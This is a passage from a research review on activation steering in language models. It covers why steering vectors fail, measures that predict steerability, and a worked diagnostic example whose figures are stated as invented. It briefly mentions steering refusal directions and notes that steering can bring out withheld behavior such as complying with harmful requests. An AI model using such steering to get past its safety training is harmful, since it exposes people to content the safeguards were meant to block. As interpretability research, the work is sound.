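In the same experiment, one prompt format increased directional agreement between pairs without improving steering. Its prompts contained an instruction but no answer letter, and for most behaviors ten pairs were enough to give a stable vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all the data. This is probably because every positive prompt contained the same instruction, so its effect was part of every difference. Agreement may help a researcher compare behaviors under one prompt format, but it isn't a good basis for choosing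 the format.

### Overlap between the classes

A vector may also fail because activations with and without the concept overlap along it. The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart the two classes are compared with how much each of them varies:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the positive and negative activations onto the steering vector, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the standard deviations of those projections. If both distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are 4 apart, d′ is 4, and a threshold at the midpoint classifies about 98 percent of activations correctly. If the averages are only 1 apart, as in the earlier formality example, d′ is 1 and the accuracy is 69 percent. Steering at a strength of 1 then moves an activation by no more than the normal variation within a class.

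Across the 36 datasets, a higher d′ correlated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. It also correlated with directional agreement, so the two measurements aren't independent evidence. When the pairs' differences point in conflicting directions, their average shrinks, which brings the two classes closer together.

Braun's thesis repeats the analysis along directions found by logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Along these directions, the two classes overlapped little or not at all, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. But Braun trained the classifiers and measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations. With so few activations in 4,096 dimensions, clean separation is weak evidence that the classes really differ.

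Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Half of each dataset served to compute the vector and the predictors, and the other half to measure steerability, defined as the same slope that Tan and colleagues used. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

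ratio = |v|² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

This ratio counts variation in every direction, while d′ counts only variation along the vector. The researchers also tested manifold capacity, which reflects how few dimensions are needed to keep the two classes separable, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the pairs' differences vary along. The table shows how strongly each measurement correlated with steerability.

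| Measurement | Range across six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for the dataset removes differences between behaviors, so the remaining correlation suggests that the ratio can help choose a layer. Controlling for the layer instead removes differences between layers, so the remaining correlation suggests that the ratio can also help identify which behaviors will respond to steering. The vector's length may inflate these correlations too, because both the ratio and the slope depend on it.

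To examine why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction and a set of unrelated features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. It correlated much more weakly with the number of active unrelated features (−0.33) and hardly at all with how much the features' directions overlapped. Each artificial concept had a single true direction, so a low ratio meant that the average had missed it. A low ratio could mean the same in a real model.

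Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviors, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a reason to doubt such predictors. Differences in measurement may explain why other studies did find a correlation. Those studies used multiple-choice questions for both training and testing, while Bas and Novak tested written answers and used ratings that don't show how much steering changed them. Von Rütte and colleagues did measure changes in written answers, and detection accuracy clearly predicted steering only for truthfulness. The case for separation as a predictor therefore rests on multiple-choice tests.

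### Concepts that are present but not connected to the output

A direction that separates the classes perfectly may still have no effect on the output. Suppose the first number in an activation differs between odd and even inputs, but only the second affects the logits of "odd" and "even". A detector that uses the first number is always right, but changing that number doesn't change either logit.

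In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa proposes a measurement called linear accessibility to predict where steering will work. A transformer's final step rescales the last layer's activation and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer. Linear accessibility at a layer is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the highest logit to the correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Calculating it requires no training or steering.

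Billa tested the measurement on pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". Each concept had about 22 items per answer, in four sentence templates. Billa computed the difference in means at every layer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and recorded the largest increase in the target token's probability. Across up to 24 concepts, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

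| Answers | Highest accessibility | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| Even or odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| Positive or negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Fast or slow | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Dangerous or safe | 0.00 | 0.001 |

Billa suggests that steering will fail if accessibility stays below 0.05 and will probably work if it exceeds 0.1. In Gemma 2 2B, the lower threshold predicted failure well. None of the eight concepts below 0.05 with a steering result gained even 1 percentage point. The upper threshold was a less reliable predictor of success, since five of the 12 concepts above 0.1 gained less than 5 points.

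The many concepts with almost no accessibility and no steering effect also raise the overall correlation. Among concepts above 0.1, it falls to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each figure comes from at most 14 concepts. The correlation also depends on the controlled format. In an earlier comparison of concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A researcher therefore could not rely on accessibility to choose between, say, an arithmetic task and a geography task.

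Some of the exceptions have explanations. For parity, the steering vector favored so many other tokens that "odd" ranked below 13,000th when Billa multiplied the vector by the output matrix. The explanation for gender is less clear. The paper says steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012 because it was already about 0.4, but a probability of 0.4 could still have risen much further. The paper's list of results also gives a different gain for gender, 0.151.

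### Factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B

Billa also studied five kinds of factual and word tasks in Gemma 2 2B: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. The tasks' linear accessibility was zero through layer 15 (of 26, numbered from 0) and rose sharply near the end. To test whether the information was present earlier, Billa trained a probe, a small nonlinear network that adjusts each activation before the output step. For sequences, the probe was right 91 percent of the time at layer 5. For geography, it eventually reached 100 percent, while linear accessibility never exceeded 28 percent.

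Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect on any of the five tasks. Billa attributes this to information that is present but not yet in a form the output step can use. Billa claims that the nonlinear probe scored above 70 percent on all five tasks at layer 15, but the paper's results show a best score at any layer of 65 percent for word changes and 63 percent for analogies. The explanation therefore fits arithmetic, geography and sequences better than it fits word changes and analogies.

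The effect of a steering vector can depend on the layer where it is added. Billa computed a vector from prompts whose answer was "Paris" and prompts whose answer was "London". Adding it at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

An ordinary linear probe would not have found the best layer for steering. Logistic regression classified the answers with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

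Billa also claims that no steering method can work when even the nonlinear probe fails, because the model doesn't yet represent the concept. That claim is too strong, since a probe trained on a few hundred prompts can miss information the model does represent, and Billa didn't test any nonlinear steering methods.

### Does the result depend on single tokens?

Linear accessibility and Billa's steering effect both depend on the same token and output matrix, so some correlation between them follows almost by definition. If the output step already gives the right answer when applied to a layer's activation, moving that activation toward another answer should also change the model's output, unless later layers undo the change.

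The test is narrow, as the results for sentiment show. Steering toward the tokens "positive" and "negative" raised the target's probability by only 0.019 in Gemma 2 2B, although sentiment is among the easier things to steer in written text. The low score may mean only that a sentiment vector doesn't make the model name the sentiment. Refusal has no single correct token either. In a demonstration on refusal with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, Billa predicted the steering effect from how well the classes separated. The correlation across layers was 0.945, which is evidence that separation predicts steering, but not that linear accessibility does.

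Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use a more general measurement. They represent a concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and calculate how a small push along a vector changes their total probability. Their calculation follows the push through all the remaining layers, which the logit lens skips. It gives a product of three factors:

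change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here v is the steering vector, and Jv is the change it causes in every token's logit. The list r has a 1 for each token that belongs to the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The factor σ(Jv), called capacity, is large if the vector changes some likely tokens' logits more than others'. If all logits rise equally, the probabilities stay the same and capacity is zero. The correlation, called alignment, is positive if the vector raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to those of other tokens, and negative if it lowers them.

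The remaining factor, σ(r), is responsiveness. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, σ(r) equals √(q(1 − q)), which is largest at q = 0.5. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logits of the concept's tokens and doesn't change the other logits. It raises a total probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 1 percent only to 2.7 percent.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at five depths in each. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 percent.

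Low probability could help explain why steering toward exact wording did so poorly in the SteerEval tests. A word like "hooray" is very unlikely at most points in a text, so moderate steering hardly changes how often it appears. But a trained vector partly succeeded in those tests, so low probability doesn't make steering impossible.

Capacity also helps explain why a vector that detects a concept well may steer it poorly. The models' outputs were sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions in activation space, roughly 1 percent of the dimensions. Difference-in-means vectors had 26 percent more capacity than linear probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive part of the space, the median steering score improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3 percent.

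Their method can also add up effects over later tokens, as they did for nine positions when comparing the capacity of different vectors. This makes it broader than a test of one output token, but it still requires a list of words that express the concept. Such a list is easier to write for a place name than for honesty or an unusual style of argument.

### More concepts than dimensions

Concept directions can't all be perpendicular if a model has more concepts than dimensions. Gao and colleagues argue from this that steering toward one concept unavoidably affects others, and that these side effects make some failures impossible to predict.

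The argument proves that some overlap exists, but not that it is large. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a model could represent far more than 4,096 concepts with little interference between any two. Related concepts can overlap much more, as the Kantian and utilitarian vectors did.

Gao and colleagues call their account the cylindrical representation hypothesis. For each prompt, they compare the model's activation with the one it produces when it is also instructed to include the concept. The difference is the axis of an imaginary cylinder. Because a steering vector is an average over many other examples, it usually points partly along this axis and partly to the side. The sideways part brings in other concepts. In some directions around the axis, called sectors, it helps the target concept appear, and in others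 it delays or suppresses it.

Knowing only the axis and the steering vector is provably not enough to reliably identify which sectors help. For example, suppose the direction for humor is (1, 0), politeness is (0, 1) and warmth is (0.71, 0.71). A difference vector of (0.71, 0.71) could come from warmth alone or from equal amounts of humor and politeness. The same sideways push could have different effects in these two cases, even though the difference vector is identical.

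The researchers tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, at two layers of each. They reduced the sideways part of the vectors in steps. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, but the text also broke down sooner. This fits the hypothesis, but reducing part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, and the weaker push could explain both effects even if there is no cylinder.

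Another test compared pairs of prompts with similar axes. If the axis determined the helpful sectors, the concept should have appeared at similar steering strengths for both prompts. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This supports the claim that similarity between axes doesn't predict success, but noise in the ratings or measured strengths would also weaken the correlation.

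The most direct evidence comes from individual prompts. For each prompt, the researchers optimized vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a chosen sentence, then used PCA to find the axis and two sideways directions. When they tested many positions around the axis, some sideways directions consistently made the sentence more likely and others made it less likely. These regions stayed in about the same place as steering became stronger, but the pattern differed between prompts.

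Shafran and Geva likewise found that the most effective direction for a concept changes from one text to another. This may explain why some examples are anti-steerable even when the vector is good. Gao and colleagues proved a limit on predictions made from the axis and the steering vector. Shafran and Geva's calculation also uses information about the later layers, so that limit may not apply to it.

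### Concepts that need several directions

Some concepts may have no single direction that works. Appropriateness, which depends on both the request and the reply, may be one of them.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) measures how many directions it takes to both produce a behavior when added and suppress it when removed. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five directions together did not give reliable control. So two behaviors with the same name can differ greatly in how hard they are to steer.

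A concept may also follow a curve in activation space. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that the straight path between some personas crosses regions with no observed activations, where the model behaves incoherently. For other pairs, the straight path nearly coincides with one that follows the data. The ratio of the two path lengths indicates in advance whether a curved method is worth using. *Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly found that, in artificial data, curved steering outperformed straight steering when the data lay on a strongly curved surface, and that the gap widened as steering became stronger.

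Intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor among the four measurements that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested. It reflects all the variation among the pairs' differences, including variation unrelated to the concept, so it can be high even for a concept with one effective direction.

### Predictors available before steering

Most of these measurements need only recorded activations, but some need information that a researcher may not have in advance.

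| Measurement | What it needs | Steering needed first? | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | Contrastive pairs | No | 36 behaviors in one model, 38 datasets in six newer models |
| Discriminability index | Labeled activations | No | 36 behaviors in one model |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Labeled activations | No | 38 datasets in six models |
| Linear accessibility | Prompts with a one-token answer | No | Up to 24 concepts in five models |
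| Capacity, responsiveness and alignment | A vector, a list of words and a calculation for each text | No | 50 concepts in four models |
| Sideways part of the vector | Each prompt with and without the concept | No | 100 concepts, mainly in two models |
| Fan and colleagues' predictor | Activations from the start of a steered answer | Yes | 30 concepts held out from training |

The signal-to-noise ratio had an overall correlation of 0.76 with steerability, but testing a correlation in several models is different from predicting the result for a new concept. If both measures follow bell-shaped distributions, the ratio would place a behavior in the correct half of the steerability ranking about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to help decide which behaviors to try first, but not to rule one out.

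Linear accessibility has the best evidence of transfer between models. Scores from Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects with a rank correlation of 0.88 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Billa therefore suggests screening concepts on a small model before steering a larger one. But every model was tested on the same concepts, so these tests don't show how well the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 would work for new concepts.

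Fan and colleagues tested their predictor on new concepts, but it uses activations from the first part of a steered answer. Researchers can use it to stop generating an answer that is predicted to fail, but they must already have a vector and a steering strength to try. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies a stricter test to directions from sparse autoencoders. It uses three geometric measurements taken before steering to predict how strong the steering must be, and checks the predictions on directions left out of the fitting. The tests cover Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

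## Does a failed vector show that a concept cannot be steered?

A failed vector shows only that one direction, computed from one dataset and added at one layer and strength, did not change the output as intended. To show that the concept can't be steered, a researcher would have to establish that no direction would have worked, which is much harder.

The claim that a concept cannot be steered, taken literally, is almost always false for a single input. Subramani and colleagues in 2022, and later Gao and colleagues, used numerical search to find vectors that make a model write a chosen sentence. A more useful definition is that a concept can be steered if one vector works on inputs that weren't used to compute it, while the text stays fluent and other concepts change little.

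Nobody can try every direction, so a failed vector cannot prove that a concept is unsteerable. Failures across several datasets, read-out methods, layers and strengths are better evidence than a single failure. The strongest evidence is the failure of a vector trained directly on the model's output, because training can search the whole space rather than being limited to the direction a formula returns. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the tested model and to steering with a single fixed vector.

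### Failures that came from the setup

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show how much a small choice can matter in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, academic experts and moods. For each concept, they gave the model general statements such as "Life is what you make of it", and before half of them they added an instruction, such as to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage.

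Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the turn label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The researchers kept the model, the prompts and the read-out method fixed and changed only which of these tokens they read. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully.

| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
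|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

An earlier study read its vectors from activations at the closing marker. A researcher using that token would conclude that moods are easy to steer and fears are nearly impossible to steer, but vectors read at the opening marker work for about three-quarters of the fears. The pattern was similar with difference in means, PCA and two kinds of regression.

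No single token was best for every class, and there are 4³² ways to choose one of four tokens at each of 32 layers. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore picked the token with the highest attention weight on the instruction at each layer, which raised the average from 49.3 to 78.2 percent. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the attention weights, so that prompts on which the instruction had little influence counted less. The full method steered about 95 percent of the concepts and failed on roughly 25. With the original token, half of the benchmark would have looked unsteerable.

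A vector can also fail because it was computed from one kind of text and tested on another. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which vectors computed from multiple-choice answers had limited effect on open-ended text. That work computed no vectors from open-ended answers, so it can't show whether the behaviors themselves resist steering in open-ended text.

A vector may also fail because it is applied at the wrong strength. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the share of answers showing the intended behavior rose for strengths between 0 and 6 and decreased outside that range. These are averages over many behaviors, so the useful range for any one of them may be narrower.

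### Repairing a weak vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve vectors that steer weakly in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They suspected that varied datasets leave unrelated features in the vector, so they passed each recorded activation through a sparse autoencoder and selected the dictionary directions whose scores differed most between positive and negative examples, relative to their variance. They multiplied those scores by a factor m, between 10 and 100, then rebuilt the activations and computed the concept vector from them.

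For difference in means, the effect of this procedure follows from the algebra. If δ is the original vector, wⱼ a selected direction and Δaⱼ the difference between its average scores in the two classes, the new vector is

δ + (m − 1) × (sum of Δaⱼwⱼ over the selected directions)

With m = 20, the selected directions contribute 20 times as much, and the rest of the vector stays the same. The noise therefore remains but makes up a smaller share of the vector. The new vector is also usually longer, so comparing it fairly with the original requires adjusting the steering strength.

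The paper reports that success rates rose by 4 to 16 percent on six difficult concepts. These figures are percentage points, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B range from 2 to 16. Each gain is the number of successes with steering minus the number without it, divided by 50 test questions, so a gain of 2 points is one more successful answer. Adding back the unsteered successes gives the following counts out of 50.

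| Concept | Unsteered | Difference in means | Denoised | Linear probe | Denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 11 | 20 | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 34 | 48 | 49 | 37 | 44 |
| Short-term reward | 17 | 23 | 26 | 24 | 26 |
| Positive product reviews | 12 | 31 | 34 | 21 | 23 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 30 | 40 | 48 | 36 | 41 |
| Positive tweets | 27 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 31 |

Denoising with difference in means gained only one answer for corrigibility, but the ordinary vector had already succeeded on 48 of 50 questions, which left only two to gain. For tweets, the best result was four answers above the unsteered model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

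Denoising helped in all 12 comparisons, but only the gain from 40 to 48 exceeds two standard errors. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of m and the number of selected directions in this model, which gave the denoised vectors more chances to do well. They describe no separate validation questions, so some of the gain may come from choosing a setting that scored well by chance.

In Gemma 2 2B, no method raised sycophancy above 13 successes, from 12 without steering. For political speech, all four methods gained the same 16 points because the unsteered model already succeeded on 42 of 50 questions and every method reached 50. This result therefore can't show whether denoising helps. The failures were sycophancy in the Gemma model and, less clearly, positive tweets in both models. Zhao and colleagues steered each model at only one late layer, so they did not search broadly for a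 setting that would steer either concept.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness: the difference in means is zero when two classes have the same average activation, even if one class's activations spread more widely. For example, if an activation is a single number that is 3 or −3 with the concept and 1 or −1 without it, both averages are zero. Halving only the negative numbers gives 3 and −1.5 with the concept and 1 and −0.5 without it. The averages are then 0.75 and 0.25, which differ by 0.5.

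The full method multiplies the activation by a random matrix to get a longer list of 8,192 or 16,384 numbers, then shrinks the negative ones. In this larger space, it adds the difference in means, then reverses both steps to return to the original space. Different activations therefore move by different amounts. In the one-number example, adding 0.5 and reversing the halving takes 1 to 1.5, which is closer to 3, but takes −1 to 0, which is farther from −3. Pham and colleagues prove that the larger space can separate the classes better under certain assumptions, but the example shows that better separation doesn't guarantee better steering.

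Their results are mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, they measured the average probability of the intended answer on 50 multiple-choice questions per behavior. Random projection beat ordinary difference in means on five of six behaviors, mostly by a few points. For hallucination, difference in means barely raised the probability (from 0.29 to 0.30), and random projection raised it only to 0.35. Random projection suppressed hallucination much better, lowering the probability to 0.08, compared with 0.24 for difference in means.

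For short-term reward, difference in means raised the probability from 0.24 to 0.82, while random projection raised it to 0.67. Short-term reward was among the behaviors that steered poorly in the older Llama and Qwen models Tan and colleagues tested, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

On the truthfulness test, 38.5 percent of Gemma 2 2B's answers were both true and informative without steering, compared with 40.6 percent with an existing method and 42.7 percent with random projection. The test used about 40 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 8 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

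### Vectors trained on the output

Cleaning or projecting activations can only help if the recordings contain the information needed to steer. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) built a case where the recordings lack this information. They used a small neural network trained to walk through a grid to a goal, rather than a language model. Two routes led to the goal, and the unsteered network took the upper one with probability 0.43. The researchers tried to raise that probability without retraining the network.

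| Method | Probability of the upper route |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 |
| Random vector | 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.41 |
| K-Steer, a nonlinear method | 0.45 |
| Trained vector | 0.82 |

At the fork, the network's input shows the same surroundings whichever route it takes next, so its activation is the same for both routes and the contrast is exactly zero. The activations differ only after the choice, so a vector computed from those later activations describes where the network ended up, and there is no reason to expect it to influence the turn. K-Steer, which trains a nonlinear classifier and pushes activations toward the desired class, uses the same recordings and fails for the same reason.

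The trained vector comes from the network's actions:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of the action the network took, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the activation to make that action more likely. G is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline that doesn't depend on the action. The vector shifts toward making actions that led to the preferred route more likely and actions that led to the other route less likely. The two gradients differ at the fork even though the activations there are identical. The method still worked with one example of each route, so it didn't depend on having more data. It acted on two layers, while the other methods acted on one, but this can't explain a contrast of zero.

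A similar problem could arise in language models. Activations recorded halfway through a joke may represent text that contains a joke, while the computation that led the model to tell one happened several tokens earlier. Contrastive pairs with different answer letters avoid a difference of exactly zero, because the two inputs already differ at the token where researchers record activations.

In language models, too, training vectors on the output has helped with concepts that difference in means steered badly. It partly succeeded with exact wording, and ReFT-r1 more than doubled the average AxBench score. But a trained vector can fail because of how it was trained. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compared training objectives for the same kinds of intervention on AxBench concepts. An objective based on preferences between outputs consistently did better than one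 that made the example texts more probable. The margin was large in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and smaller in the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion. Researchers should therefore try more than one training objective before calling a concept unsteerable.

### When steering works for the wrong reason

Successful steering should be interpreted with the same caution, since a vector can produce the intended behavior without representing the intended concept. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that many vectors for correctness, safety or bias mainly track which answer the model already assigns high probability. They tested this in the 4-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on social bias and one on safety. Their vector was the average activation for correct answers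 minus the average for wrong ones.

The researchers then applied this one vector to questions where the model already favored the correct answer and to questions where it favored the wrong one. In both datasets, steering helped the answer the model already favored more than it helped the other answer.

A vector that strengthens whichever answer a model already favors could pass an ordinary test for correctness. Suppose the model favors the correct answer on 80 of 100 two-choice questions, and steering adds 10 percentage points to the probability of the favored answer. The correct answer's average probability rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, so the vector appears to promote correctness. The other 20 questions would count as anti-steerable, because steering lowers the correct answer's probability on them.

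Detectors can mislead in the same way. Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of wrong answers, labeled only by which answer the model found more probable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, these probes picked the correct answer on 78 percent of new science questions. Ranking the answers by the average log-probability of their text picked the correct one only 50 percent of the time. Most of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers, so it may not extend to tone or style, and the steering reversal comes from a single model.

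*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with vectors meant to correct faulty reasoning. Tests on rules that the model already handles well show that steering often just biases the model toward one label. If a model wrongly calls many arguments valid, for instance, steering it toward "invalid" will fix those errors but also make some correct answers wrong.

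*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. Shukla reasons that if they do, decomposing a vector with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the dictionary direction for its concept. The test covered 950 concepts, from AxBench and a set on computer security, with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The 20 strongest directions included the matching one in at most 0.4 percent of cases. No combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

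A list of 20 directions drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would include any given direction 0.12 percent of the time. Vectors computed by formula overlapped mostly with the dictionary's directions for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effect on behavior and were almost at right angles to the directions for their concepts.

This result depends on the dictionary being a good reference. Labels can be wrong, and several directions may share a concept. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) found further problems by feeding a corrigibility vector and an all-zero vector, which contains no concept, into a sparse autoencoder for the same Gemma model. Four of the five strongest directions were the same for both, and the strongest scored 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for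 the zeros.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder adds a constant to each score to offset a component that normal activations always contain. A concept vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks that component, so the constant dominates its scores. Lengthening the vector doesn't restore the component.

Sparse autoencoders also can't assign negative scores, although a steering vector may work partly by reducing a direction's activity. In Mayne and colleagues' contrastive examples, 51.2 percent of the active directions were more active in the negative examples. When a vector points away from one of these directions, the autoencoder gives that direction a score of zero and may instead activate an unrelated direction that points the opposite way.

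Comparing a vector with the dictionary's directions, without using the encoder, avoids the problem with the constant and allows negative values, but it still relies on the labels. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the positive and negative activations through the autoencoder separately and then subtracting the results, which would be a fairer version of Shukla's test.

A forum post, *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering*, describes a vector whose dictionary directions did match its concept. The vector controls neuroticism, and 11 of its 32 strongest directions were related to the trait. A vector rebuilt from those 32 alone still steered the model. A result for one trait can't outweigh a result for 950 concepts, but it shows that the overlap can be substantial. For now, Shukla's result is good evidence that steering a model successfully with a vector doesn't establish what the vector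 represents, and weaker evidence that the vectors don't represent their concepts.

### Diagnosing a failure

A few quick tests can narrow down why a vector failed. Suppose a researcher wants a model to sound nostalgic and computes a difference-in-means vector from nostalgic and neutral stories. The model answers 200 new questions, and a judge rates every answer from 0 to 10 for nostalgia, sadness and fluency. All the numbers below are invented.

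| Condition | Nostalgia | Sadness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.5 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 random vectors, average | 2.0 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Difference in means, strength 1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Difference in means, strength 2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Trained vector | 6.1 | 1.8 | 8.4 |

At a strength of 1, the vector appears to fail, raising the nostalgia rating by only 0.4. An instruction in the prompt raises the rating to 7.5, so the model can sound nostalgic and the judge can recognize it. If the instruction had failed too, the model might lack the ability or the judge might be missing it, and we could conclude little about steering from the vector's failure. Steering might still work in that case, because it can bring out behavior that a model has learned to withhold, such as complying with harmful requests.

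Next, the researcher checks whether the small increase is real by adding 20 random vectors of the same length at the same place. Suppose their average ratings fall between 1.8 and 2.3. If the concept vector were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring above all 20, so it probably has a weak effect. If several random vectors had also reached 2.4, the researcher would have no evidence of an effect specific to this direction. Beating random vectors is easy, however, because models barely respond to most directions.

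The average may also combine opposite changes. Suppose 120 answers become more nostalgic, by 1.5 points on average, and 80 become less so, by 1.25. The average change over all 200 is then (180 − 100) / 200 = 0.4, as observed. Two unsteered runs would also differ somewhat, so the researcher needs to measure that variation first. If it is much smaller than these changes, the vector has a strong effect whose sign depends on the question, and it may be usable on the questions where it works. If every answer had instead risen by about 0.4, the effect would be weak but consistent, and a higher steering strength would be worth trying.

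Sadness rose from 1.5 to 3.9, six times as much as nostalgia did. The nostalgic stories were probably also sadder than the neutral ones, so the vector mostly captured sadness, much as the appropriateness vectors mostly changed compliance. If so, its failure is almost no evidence about whether nostalgia can be steered. Writing pairs of stories that are equally sad would remove the problem. This explanation would be less likely if no other rating had changed, but a judge can only detect changes in the concepts that the researcher asks it to rate.

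Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 raises the nostalgia score to 4.4 but lowers fluency from about 8.6 to 3.1. If a few strengths in between give no better compromise, this vector has no useful setting. If fluency had stayed near 8.6, the only problem would have been that the first strength was too low.

Finally, the researcher trains a vector on the model's output, at the same layer and with separate questions. Steering with this vector gives a nostalgia score of 6.1, with little change in sadness or fluency. A single direction can therefore steer this model toward nostalgia, and the original failure came from the stories or the read-out method. This result does not establish whether the trained vector represents nostalgia.

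If the trained vector had failed too, its rating on the training questions would help explain why. A high rating there and a low one on new questions would suggest that the vector had fitted the examples too closely and needed more data. Low ratings on both would mean either that the training went badly or that no single vector at that layer can steer the model toward nostalgia. Training again with other starting points, objectives and layers can help distinguish these explanations. If every attempt fails while the prompt still works, the researcher has good grounds for saying that adding one fixed vector doesn't steer this model toward nostalgia.
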